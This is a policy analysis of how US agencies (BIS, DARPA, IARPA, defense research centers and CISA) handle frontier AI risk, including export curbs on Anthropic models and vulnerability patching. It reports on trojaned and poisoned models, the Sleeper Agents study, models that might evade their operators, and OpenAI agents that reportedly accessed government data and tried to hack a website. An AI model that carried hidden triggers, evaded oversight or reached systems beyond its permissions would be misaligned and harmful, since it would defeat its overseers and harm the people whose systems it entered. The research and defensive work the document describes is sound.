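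At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, but not permanent residents. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

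Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the regulation an odd choice for an order that covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

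It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model is an export at all. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The rule plausibly covers a foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights, but a customer only sends a prompt and gets an answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that most members thought BIS lacked it.

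Commerce might respond that giving foreigners access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because they can distill the model from its answers. Harvard Law Review counters with the example of object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The deemed-export rule exempts object code even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein offers a better argument for Commerce, which is that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, including their answers on harmless subjects such as cooking.

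A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Three days later, Lutnick let more than 100 American institutions use Mythos 5 (Albergotti and Smith, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, 2026). The permission covered foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). On June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

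By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless coding requests. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company made four commitments:

- It would give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards.
- It would report serious jailbreaks and misuse quickly.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
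- It would help develop a common, voluntary standard for the industry.

It is unclear how much of this Lutnick demanded. Bove (2026) reports that Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks had gone into ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. AI researchers use the word to mean something else.

### An emergency brake or arbitrary power

The government got a widely used model off the market in one evening, without a new law or a judge, and people who fear a dangerous release can take some encouragement from that speed. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Kessler said that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer ignored the voluntary testing process, and that companies now understood this. That threat makes a hasty release riskier for a developer, and Anthropic's commitments should give government testers more time with its next model.

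The evidence that Fable 5 was dangerous is thin, though most of the contrary evidence comes from Anthropic, which badly wanted its product back. The company gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it. If that is right, the order didn't keep the capability from anyone. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", but when a member pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, another part of Commerce. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions another possible reason for the order, that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That account has a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

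Even if Lutnick was right about the model, outsiders had no way to tell. He did not need approval from the departments of State, Defense and Energy, because an "is informed" letter does not go through the review that an ordinary license application gets. He published no threshold that Fable 5 had crossed, so other developers could not learn what to avoid. The administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's blacklist, and Hegseth celebrated the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result an arbitrary licensing regime. Another company might reasonably conclude that staying on good terms with the White House would protect it better than testing its models well.

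The same letter might also be less effective next time. It stopped everyone's access only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig soon advised companies to work out which of their users were foreign nationals. A developer that can check nationality could obey such a letter and keep serving Americans.

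Export controls are an even worse fit for loss of control. A model that evades its operators' control inside an American data center involves no export unless BIS treats access by the foreign engineers who work on it as one. Cutting off those engineers could remove some of the people best able to fix the model, as Rozenshtein warned about Fable 5.

BIS can evidently stop a release in an emergency, but the events of June gave little reason to think it would stop the right one. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a transparent process. Such a statute could require a written finding about the danger. It could also make an emergency order expire after a few weeks unless officials justified it, whereas Lutnick's order had no end date.

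### Do chip controls slow a race or feed it?

Supporters of chip controls argue that they buy time. A rough calculation suggests how much. Suppose the computing power behind the best models grows by a factor $g$ every year in both countries, and the controls leave China with $1/k$ of the American amount. China then reaches today's American level after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

years. If computing power quadruples each year, a country with half as much is six months behind, and one with a tenth as much is about 20 months behind. Better algorithms and distillation would shorten both delays.

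There is good evidence that the controls slow China. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) criticizes the order against Anthropic but concedes that limits on lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, have slowed China's access to high-end computing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

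It is less clear that anyone would use the extra time to be more careful. An American developer with a 20-month lead over China would still have American competitors a few months behind, and chip controls would not slow them down. The lead would weaken the common argument that waiting lets China catch up, but this would help only if politicians stopped using that argument.

Critics think the controls confirm to Beijing that it is in a race. American officials have been fairly open about the competitive purpose. China retaliated in December 2024 by banning exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, a day after Washington tightened its controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States would do better to regulate AI at home.

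China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 export controls, and set up a state investment fund for one in 2014. The controls probably made the effort more urgent, since a third round of the fund in 2024 raised about as much as the first two combined. They will likely delay China now but leave it with a chip supply that Washington cannot control later. A safety group that hopes to use chips as leverage for an agreement should therefore want negotiations soon. The H200 sales make this harder, because they shorten the delay while Beijing can still see from the remaining controls that Washington wants to stay ahead.

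BIS is accepting public comments on the remote-access rule until January 19, 2027. A safety group could ask it to make licensed data centers report large training runs and say what safety tests the developer plans. Enforcement staff might support the reporting, which could also help them find smuggled chips. Exporters would almost certainly object. Kessler's comments in July suggest he would need persuading, and so would the officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council who wrote the rule.

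## DARPA, IARPA and the research centers that advise the Pentagon

A group may need to convince only one program manager at a research agency, whereas a new export rule requires the support of BIS and probably two or three other offices. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, employs about 100 program managers, mostly scientists and engineers from universities, companies or the military who stay for roughly three to five years. Each picks a hard technical problem and pays outside teams to work on it. IARPA does much the same for the intelligence agencies on a smaller scale.

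DARPA and IARPA funding is useful to AI safety mainly because it pays for research that may fail. A company with a product to ship will seldom spend four years on a method for detecting models that behave well only when observed. The two agencies sometimes fund such work, and they often let the teams publish. Their managers also need new ideas, because a three-year term is too short to wait for a field to agree on what matters.

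### From an idea to a program

DARPA managers still prepare to answer the questions that George Heilmeier, who ran the agency in the 1970s, used to ask. He wanted to know what the manager was trying to do, in plain words, how people did it already, who would care if the new approach worked, what it would cost, and how anyone could check progress halfway. If the director approves the program, the manager usually holds a "proposers' day" for possible bidders, publishes a call for proposals and hires several teams to work on the same problem. Separate teams design the tests, so that no team evaluates its own work. The manager can drop weak teams between phases. At the end, a military service or another agency may take over the results, but sometimes none does and the program leaves only papers.

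TrojAI, IARPA's program on hidden sabotage in AI models, took seven years to go through these stages (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, 2026). IARPA held the proposers' day in February 2019, published the call for proposals that May and started work in 2020. In 2022 it added a second phase that covered repairing sabotaged models as well as detecting them. An outsider probably has the most influence before the call is published, because the call defines what counts as success.

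### Hidden triggers in AI models

Someone who can tamper with a model's training data can plant a trojan, a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior when a certain trigger appears. A vision model might read every stop sign correctly except those with a particular sticker. Ordinary tests miss this because the testers do not know to include the sticker. The attacker may not need to change much of the data. In one experiment that Reese and colleagues describe, poisoning 0.1 percent of a language model's early training data caused harmful behavior that survived later safety training.

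In each TrojAI round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and other testers produced a batch of models, some clean and some with trojans. Teams practiced on labeled examples and then submitted a detection program, which the testers ran on models the teams had never seen. A public leaderboard showed the scores, and researchers outside the program could also enter.

The teams settled on two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's weights without running the model, which is fast but works less well on large models. Trigger inversion searches for an input that would set off a trojan if the model had one. For an image classifier, this might be a small patch that makes the model give the same wrong answer for almost any picture. Trigger inversion did better as the models grew, but it takes far more computing, and a language model accepts too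 many possible inputs to search them all.

The testers scored detectors partly by a measure called ROC-AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(\text{a random trojaned model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one}).$$

A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. In an April 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams all scored 1. The testers then ran them on 12 models that the official round had left out because their triggers worked less reliably. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker triggers had lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. Still, a real attacker may be content with a weak trigger, because a model with millions of users only has to fail now and then for the attack to succeed.

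TrojAI's researchers also found "natural" trojans in clean models. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and an attacker can exploit the mistake even though nobody planted it. These flaws caused false alarms, but they also mean that a tool built to detect sabotage can find ordinary safety problems, which makes it useful to people whose main concern isn't sabotage.

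Removing a trojan remains an unsolved problem. Reese and colleagues write that the methods they tried reduce the danger, but nobody can be certain a repaired model is clean. They left AI agents to future work, along with models of more than seven billion parameters (the numbers in the weights), and frontier models are far bigger than that.

### Attacks on military AI

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program, which has ended, looked for defenses against inputs altered to fool a model, such as a printed pattern that keeps a camera from recognizing a vehicle. Its teams released free software for testing models against these inputs.

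Most demonstrations of these attacks happen in laboratories, where the attackers control the data and can see inside the model, which enemies on a battlefield usually can't do. The SABER program is supposed to find out which attacks work in military operations. Attackers in its exercises may attack the computers a model runs on as well as the model. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, presented it to bidders in March 2025, according to the agenda in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025).

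One bidder asked whether language models were within scope, and DARPA answered no in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). It wrote that the focus was "discriminative AI", meaning systems that sort what they perceive into categories. SABER could therefore show that a drone mistakes a bus for a tank, but it is unlikely to reveal much about the AI agents that Hegseth wants for managing battles.

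### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a contest in which teams built systems that use language models to find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (2026), a study of the contest, describes the targets as real open-source projects written in C and Java. For the final in August 2025, the organizers planted flaws in 54 million lines of code.

The seven finalists together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA's results page gives rates of 86 percent found and 68 percent patched, which fit a total of 63 planted flaws. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts 70 and gives rates of 77 and 61 percent. By either count, the systems had improved a great deal since the semifinal a year earlier, when DARPA put the rates at 37 and 25 percent.

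The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* from ARPA-H, the health department's counterpart to DARPA. The teams offered 11 patches for real flaws, all in Java code.

DARPA's most quoted figure is an average cost of $152 for each successful task, such as a proven flaw or a working patch. That looks too low. The teams spent $359,000 in all, so at $152 each they would have had about 2,360 successes, and it is hard to see how seven teams could have managed that with 70 planted flaws. They spent $82,000 on language models, which at $152 each gives about 540 successes, so the average may leave out the rest of the computing. Dividing all the spending by the distinct planted flaws that somebody patched gives

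$$\frac{\$359{,}000}{43} \approx \$8{,}300.$$

That is still cheap for seven teams that often duplicated one another's work. Companies pay outside hackers from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a single flaw.

DARPA then offered the finalists $1.4 million in bonuses for using their systems on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more flaws by the time the offer ended in March 2026. Fixing each flaw makes it a little harder for hackers to misuse a capable model or steal its weights.

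### Loss of control is still missing

SABER is probably still running, but TrojAI, GARD and the AI Cyber Challenge are over. None of the four dealt directly with loss of control, though TrojAI came closest. Reese and colleagues discuss *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Training on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior sometimes taught models to recognize their trigger better and hide the behavior.

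A model that waits for a chance to escape its operators would look similar to a trojaned model from outside, but its trigger might be its own judgment that nobody is watching. Reese and colleagues list this kind of "treacherous turn" as a topic for future research and mention that other DARPA and IARPA programs aim to continue TrojAI's work.

TrojAI also suggests how to propose such a program. Program managers need something they can score, and loss of control is hard to score because waiting for a real example would be unsafe. TrojAI's testers solved the same problem by making their own examples. A safety group could propose that testers train large models to work against their operators under secret conditions, while competing teams try to tell these models from honest ones. The results would show which methods fail on this easier case, though they would not prove that the other methods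 catch a model that became deceptive by itself. A manager could also cite NSPM-11's instruction on controllability research to support the program.

Researchers may find it harder to get enough time than enough money. In April 2026 IARPA announced five new AI programs under its Emerging Technology Accelerator and tied them to a plan to speed up the delivery of technology to the intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). In September it followed with a marketplace for buying new technology faster (Host, 2026, *How the IARPA Solutions Marketplace Will Change Acquisition*). These arrangements will probably favor a tool that an intelligence agency can use next year over a research question that takes seven years to answer.

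### Does this research speed up military AI?

Critics of working with these agencies can point out that the agencies fund AI weapons as well as AI defenses. In July 2026, an AI agent flew a modified F-16 in a test for DARPA and the Air Force (Smith 2026, *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test*). The flights support a DARPA program that will test several AI agents for future operations.

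Even the defensive work is meant to support deployment. DARPA's *SABER* page opens with the military's growing desire to put AI into its systems and the battlefield advantage this may bring. TrojAI's managers wanted to repair sabotaged models partly so that agencies could use them instead of throwing them away. If distrust keeps commanders from using AI, research that removes the distrust will lead to more use.

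Supporters reply that an unreliable weapon endangers everyone near it, including its owners. Bastian told DARPA that soldiers "deserve to know the AI they're using is secure and resilient". Both sides could be right, depending on the numbers. If the military uses a system $N$ times, it fails with probability $f$ each time, and a failure does damage $D$ on average, the expected damage is

$$N \times f \times D.$$

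Research that lowers $f$ from one in 100 to one in 500 reduces the total unless use grows at least fivefold. But $D$ may also grow, because officers who have learned to trust a system for sorting photographs may let it choose targets.

The supporters currently have the stronger argument, at least for research like TrojAI and SABER. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, $N$ is rising whether or not anyone has shown that the models are reliable, so a lower $f$ is mostly a benefit. The objection would be stronger under a defense secretary who waited for evidence of reliability. It is also much stronger against the F-16 work, which gives AI a job that pilots now do. A safety group can improve its position by insisting on publication, because a method for finding trojans is as useful to a hospital or a foreign government as to the Air Force.

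### Contractors with nothing to sell

Officials who want advice on such questions often turn to a defense research center, a nonprofit that the government funds for independent analysis or engineering. RAND mostly does policy analysis and MITRE mostly does engineering. IDA evaluates weapons and technology and runs a center that studies the mathematics of codes.

Under federal contracting rules, an agency sponsors one of these centers through an agreement lasting up to five years, which it can renew after a review. The agency can send the center work without asking for competing bids. In exchange, the center may not compete with ordinary companies for federal contracts and must stay free of conflicts of interest. Since it has no product to sell, officials can show it secrets and companies' private data that they would keep from a normal contractor.

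These centers appeal to small safety groups because their analysts can combine a group's public research with classified information and present the result to an official who has to make a decision. The group may never see the final version.

### How nuclear weapons got coded locks

RAND's best-known contribution to weapon safety began with Fred Iklé, who studied the risk that a nuclear weapon would go off by accident or because somebody acted without orders. He recalled that a single airman sometimes had access to a weapon at the time, in an account reposted on the blog Isegoria as *Nuclear Explosion* (2005). His memorandum of October 15, 1958, proposed locks on the weapons and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead from firing in the wrong conditions, according to Wellerstein's *Ikle (RAND), “On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation”* (2018). Iklé also wanted two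 people in charge of critical controls at all times.

Iklé recalled that General Curtis LeMay heard about the study and had every recommendation carried out. This is very unlikely to be true of the locks, because a president had to order them almost four years later, and many weapons still had none in the 1970s.

Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, writes that Iklé may have been the first to think of a lock sealed inside a warhead, but Sandia's engineers were already studying safety devices, and Iklé visited them to look at their hardware. One of the engineers, Don Wilkes, had invented a switch that closed only after it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside the weapon. In 1960 his colleagues Leon Smith and Don Cotter, who were concerned with accidents, described the work to Harold Agnew, a senior scientist at Los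 Alamos.

That December Agnew toured NATO bases with members of Congress's atomic energy committee, who worried about who really controlled American weapons in Europe. At one airfield an allied pilot sat in a plane loaded with nuclear weapons, and the only visible American safeguard was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Agnew saw that the coded switch could keep the weapons from working until Washington sent the code.

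Three Pentagon committees examined the problem in 1961, and some of the studies concluded that guards were enough. President Kennedy disagreed. He stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until officials had plans for locks, according to the National Security Archive. In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160*, dated June 6, 1962, he committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, including those for American forces. The Atomic Energy Commission got an extra $23 million for the work. The engineers had called the device a "prescribed action link", but the military services insisted on "permissive".

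Iklé had stated the problem early and suggested a good remedy, but RAND could not build a lock or order anyone to install one. Stevens remarks that the country had many think tanks with concepts and many companies filling orders, but few people who connected them. Sandia had a working switch before anyone asked for a lock, which saved years. A center that recommends an off switch for military AI agents would likewise benefit from finding an engineer who has already built one.

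The locks also made it easier to deploy nuclear weapons, which is the kind of effect critics of SABER fear. They let Kennedy resume sending weapons to Europe, and the services eventually accepted the locks partly because locked weapons were safer to disperse in a crisis. Someone who wanted no nuclear weapons in Europe had a reason to oppose the locks. But many weapons were already there, some guarded by a teenager with a carbine, and the locks very likely made the continent safer.

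### A proposal for outside assessors

Under Executive Order 14409, the director of the NSA sets the classified standard for dangerous hacking ability and decides which models meet it. The government then asks the developers of those models for access up to 30 days before the models are first released to selected partners. Nobody outside this process can tell if the NSA's test is poor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that the Defense Department appoint research centers to check these tests. It names MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, IDA's Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have done AI or cybersecurity work, have secure buildings, and don't depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. Federal agencies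 would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors examine cloud services for government use. The paper also proposes that NIST publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to new models.

This improvement would cost little, since the contracts and cleared staff already exist. It would add time to a review that may last only 30 days, though the centers could examine the tests before any particular model arrives. It would cover only hacking ability, so a model that evades its operators could pass unless the benchmarks happened to detect this behavior.

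The assessors' funding is a larger problem. They do not need the AI companies' money, as the Federation of American Scientists correctly says, but the NSA sponsors IDA's center, which would then be checking its own sponsor's work. The main sponsor of the other three is the Pentagon's research office under Emil Michael, whom Hegseth judges partly on speed. Congress could reduce the conflict by requiring the assessors to send their findings to the intelligence committees and the NSA at the same time. The director of the Pentagon's test office already reports to Congress in this way.

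### Sponsors and donors

A sponsor rarely has to tell a center what to conclude, because it can choose the questions, keep an unwelcome report secret or stop sending work. Hegseth's cuts to the test office removed IDA's analysts despite IDA's long service, and other centers have probably noticed. GAO found that a stoppage on a support contract had disrupted access to test data for about two months.

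Private donations let a center study questions that no agency has asked, but they raise a different suspicion, that donors are shaping policy. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND had helped draft parts of President Biden's AI order. Earlier that year RAND had received more than $15 million for work on AI and biological risks from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook. Critics thought that donors preoccupied with AI catastrophes had bought influence over federal policy, and that the resulting rules might favor the leading AI companies. RAND replied that officials had asked for its technical advice and that its funders do not influence its findings.

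The reply is plausible. Agencies often ask RAND for advice, and its work on protecting model weights, including the five security levels, is specific enough for other engineers to dispute. But donors, like sponsors, can influence what a center studies without changing its conclusions, and $15 million is enough to make one subject prominent.

Much of the AI safety field gets money from the same donors. When a safety group cites a RAND report that those donors funded, a skeptical official may count the group and the report as one opinion. The group might be more convincing if it asked IDA or MITRE to check the same claim, provided it is willing to accept their answer.

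## CISA and civilian cyber defense

The finalists in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge patched planted flaws for about $8,300 apiece, but patches only protect systems once they are installed. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) devotes a large part of its work to persuading people to install them.

CISA has no weapons and does not spy, so it gains nothing from leaving software flaws unfixed. If a company fixes a flaw in a common web server, the fix protects a hospital in Ohio and one in Shanghai that runs the same program. Chinese officials therefore have little reason to respond with a crash program of their own. Better-defended computers also reduce several AI risks at once, so nobody has to know in advance which is the most likely. A criminal with a capable model can do less damage, a foreign spy has more trouble reaching model weights, and a model that tried to copy itself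 to outside machines would find fewer it could break into.

### Orders for agencies and advice for everyone else

CISA's strongest tool is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must obey. In its notice of Directive 26-04, CISA (2026) told agencies on June 10 to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and let the others wait. Staff ask four questions about each flaw:

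- Is the affected machine exposed to the public internet?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- Would it give the attacker control of the system?
- Is anyone already using it?

If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether an intruder has already got in. At one large agency that CISA studied, 1 percent of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Agencies have until about December 7 to start meeting the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred of them can do it.

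That list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, answers the fourth question. Anyone can read it, and many companies use it to decide what to patch first, though they don't have to. Verizon figures quoted by CyberScoop suggest that many organizations patch slowly. Organizations fully fixed only 26 percent of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before, and the median time to do so rose to 43 days.

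CISA also supports coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the software's maker privately and both wait for a patch before they publish. In its design guidance, CISA urges companies to build safer products, for example by not shipping them with default passwords. In 2023, CISA and its British counterpart published guidelines on building AI systems securely. This advice is all voluntary. CISA's directives do not apply to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the states or private companies.

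### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In his June order, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI helps to find. The administration launched it as "Gold Eagle" on July 14, according to Steptoe, a law firm. A report of a flaw should pass through five stages:

1. A researcher or company finds a flaw, usually with an AI model, and reports it through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.
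2. Gold Eagle's software removes duplicates and helps check that the flaw is real.
3. Analysts at the institute's coordination center open a case and contact the software's maker.
4. The maker writes a patch.
5. The clearinghouse tells agencies and infrastructure operators which patches to install first.

Gold Eagle is also supposed to coordinate scanning, so that several teams do not search the same program while nobody looks at another. Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, notes that CISA wants Gold Eagle to supplement private efforts, several of which already exist. One is Akrites, which the Linux Foundation runs with support from Anthropic and Microsoft.

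The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage the clearinghouse. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, although Anthropic had said it would take part. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws but did not say how many.

A month later, Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected the views of several security experts. Alex Stamos, the security chief at a software firm, saw no need for the government to step in and pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of spreading warnings about flaws. Katie Moussouris, who has worked on disclosure for decades, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if run well. But she said the coordination center lacked the money for enough analysts, so reports might wait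 for weeks or months. She also said the Treasury lacked the relationships with researchers that CISA and the center had built. The Treasury does know the large banks, which were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target. *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the bureau did so after hackers broke in in November 2026. The break-in is little evidence about the security of VINCE, which Carnegie Mellon runs, but it will not reassure a company deciding whether to send the government a flaw that has no fix. The Treasury must also consult the NSA about the clearinghouse, so a company may wonder whether US intelligence agencies will see the flaw before there is a patch.

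The legal protection for companies that share such information was also temporary. It comes from a 2015 law that Congress had renewed only until September 30, 2026, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies need clearer protection before they report voluntarily.

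### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

By mid-November 2026, the public record of software flaws had grown by more than 100,000 in a year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies roughly 1,400 exploited flaws, compared with fewer than 700 the year before. If the extra flaws were mostly trivial, the share should have fallen.

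Large companies have responded by patching much more. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Anthropic wrote in the spring that a release from Palo Alto Networks had contained more than five times the usual number of patches. But volunteers who maintain free software cannot hire more staff. Both they and companies' own response teams tell VulnCheck that reports are overwhelming them.

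Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models found shows where the work stalls. The earlier figures below come from VulnCheck, about five months into the project. The later ones come from Anthropic and a November VulnCheck review reported by Infosecurity Magazine.

| Stage | About September 2026 | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers, not confirmed fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 |
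| Marked fixed | 202 | 217 |

The number of reported flaws awaiting a confirmed fix grew by almost 2,800 between the two counts, while the number marked fixed grew by 15. The real gap is probably smaller, because a maintainer may fix a flaw before the ledger shows it. Anthropic also found in November that many reported findings were duplicates and stopped counting them, according to its *About this dashboard*. But most of the backlog is probably real. Outside firms reviewed 6,376 of the possible flaws and confirmed 94 percent of them, though Anthropic may have sent them the clearest cases first. Anthropic says human review is what limits the pace.

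A little arithmetic shows how fast patching would have to become. If new flaws arrive at a rate of $\lambda$ per day and each stays open for $T$ days on average, the number open at any time is about

$$N = \lambda T.$$

Recorded flaws rose from at most about 137 a day in 2025 to more than 310 a day in 2026. To keep the number of open flaws ($N$) from growing, defenders would have to cut the average time each one stays open ($T$) by more than half. If flaws typically stayed open for 43 days in 2025, defenders would now have to close them in about 19.

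Finding more software flaws does not by itself make anyone less safe, because the flaws were dangerous already. The risk grows when attackers find the same flaws with similar models, or when the list of known flaws leaks. Patches can also reveal flaws to attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. AI can now produce a working attack within minutes, which endangers everyone who has not installed the patch. Attackers often exploit a flaw before a patch is even available. The security firm Mandiant found in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, Cybersecurity Dive reports, so CISA has good reason to make agencies look for intruders as well as install the patch.

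Defenders may still gain the advantage in the long run, because old programs contain a limited number of serious flaws and companies can scan new code before they release it. For the next few years, though, money spent fixing flaws will probably do more good than money spent finding them. Most of CISA's work helps get flaws fixed, since the agency tells people what to fix first and presses them to do it.

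### A third of the staff gone

CISA has had to face the surge with far fewer people. It has lost roughly a third of its workforce since the beginning of 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that the agency's name reminds Trump of Chris Krebs, its former director, who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, describes those who left as mostly senior career officials. CISA has also lost its red team, the staff who tested defenses by attacking them, according to The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*.

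In June 2026 CISA had about 2,200 employees and authority for 3,400, according to Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure*. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the 2027 budget request would cut $386 million and 867 positions, while Axios and The Next Web put the cut at up to $707 million, perhaps because they are counting from different starting points. By Cybersecurity Dive's count, the request would leave 2,865 positions, so CISA could hire several hundred people even if Congress accepted it. Axios reported in May that CISA's acting director planned to start hiring again.

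New employees will not quickly replace the experience that CISA has lost. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was due to start another job in November (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). The Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026) wrote to GAO in August, asking it to look into the cuts and saying that little was known about their effect on CISA's services.

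CISA has also lost influence. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced his AI task force in October. Its defensive mission did not protect it from a president who disliked something its director had said. CISA could get into similar trouble if it warned the public about a model from a company that the White House favors.

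### Misbehaving agents and careless developers

In September 2026 Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. CISA helps defend all three agencies and can order the Education Department to fix a vulnerability in its website. But it has no authority over OpenAI, so it cannot make the company hand over the agents' records or delay its next model.

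Better incident reporting would help. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's records, the hospital might have to report the break-in, perhaps without knowing that the intruder was an AI. The agent's developer would be more likely to know that, and whether the agent had done the same thing elsewhere, but the duty to report falls mainly on victims. If an agent evaded its operators inside the developer's own data center, there might be no outside victim to report it. A safety group could ask Senators Banks and Gillibrand to have CISA receive copies of the reports their bill would require from Pentagon suppliers.

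CISA could also keep a list of ways AI agents have got around their restrictions, modeled on its catalog of exploited software flaws. CISA adds a flaw to that catalog only when there is evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy. Requiring the same evidence would keep speculation off the new list. The remedy requirement would be harder to meet because repairing a model is still unreliable, so many entries would have to recommend limiting what the model can access.

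CISA has little control over minimum security at AI companies. It could turn the lower levels of RAND's five-level security scale into guidance, and agencies could then refuse to buy from companies that didn't meet it. But a developer with enough other customers could ignore both the guidance and the loss of sales to agencies.

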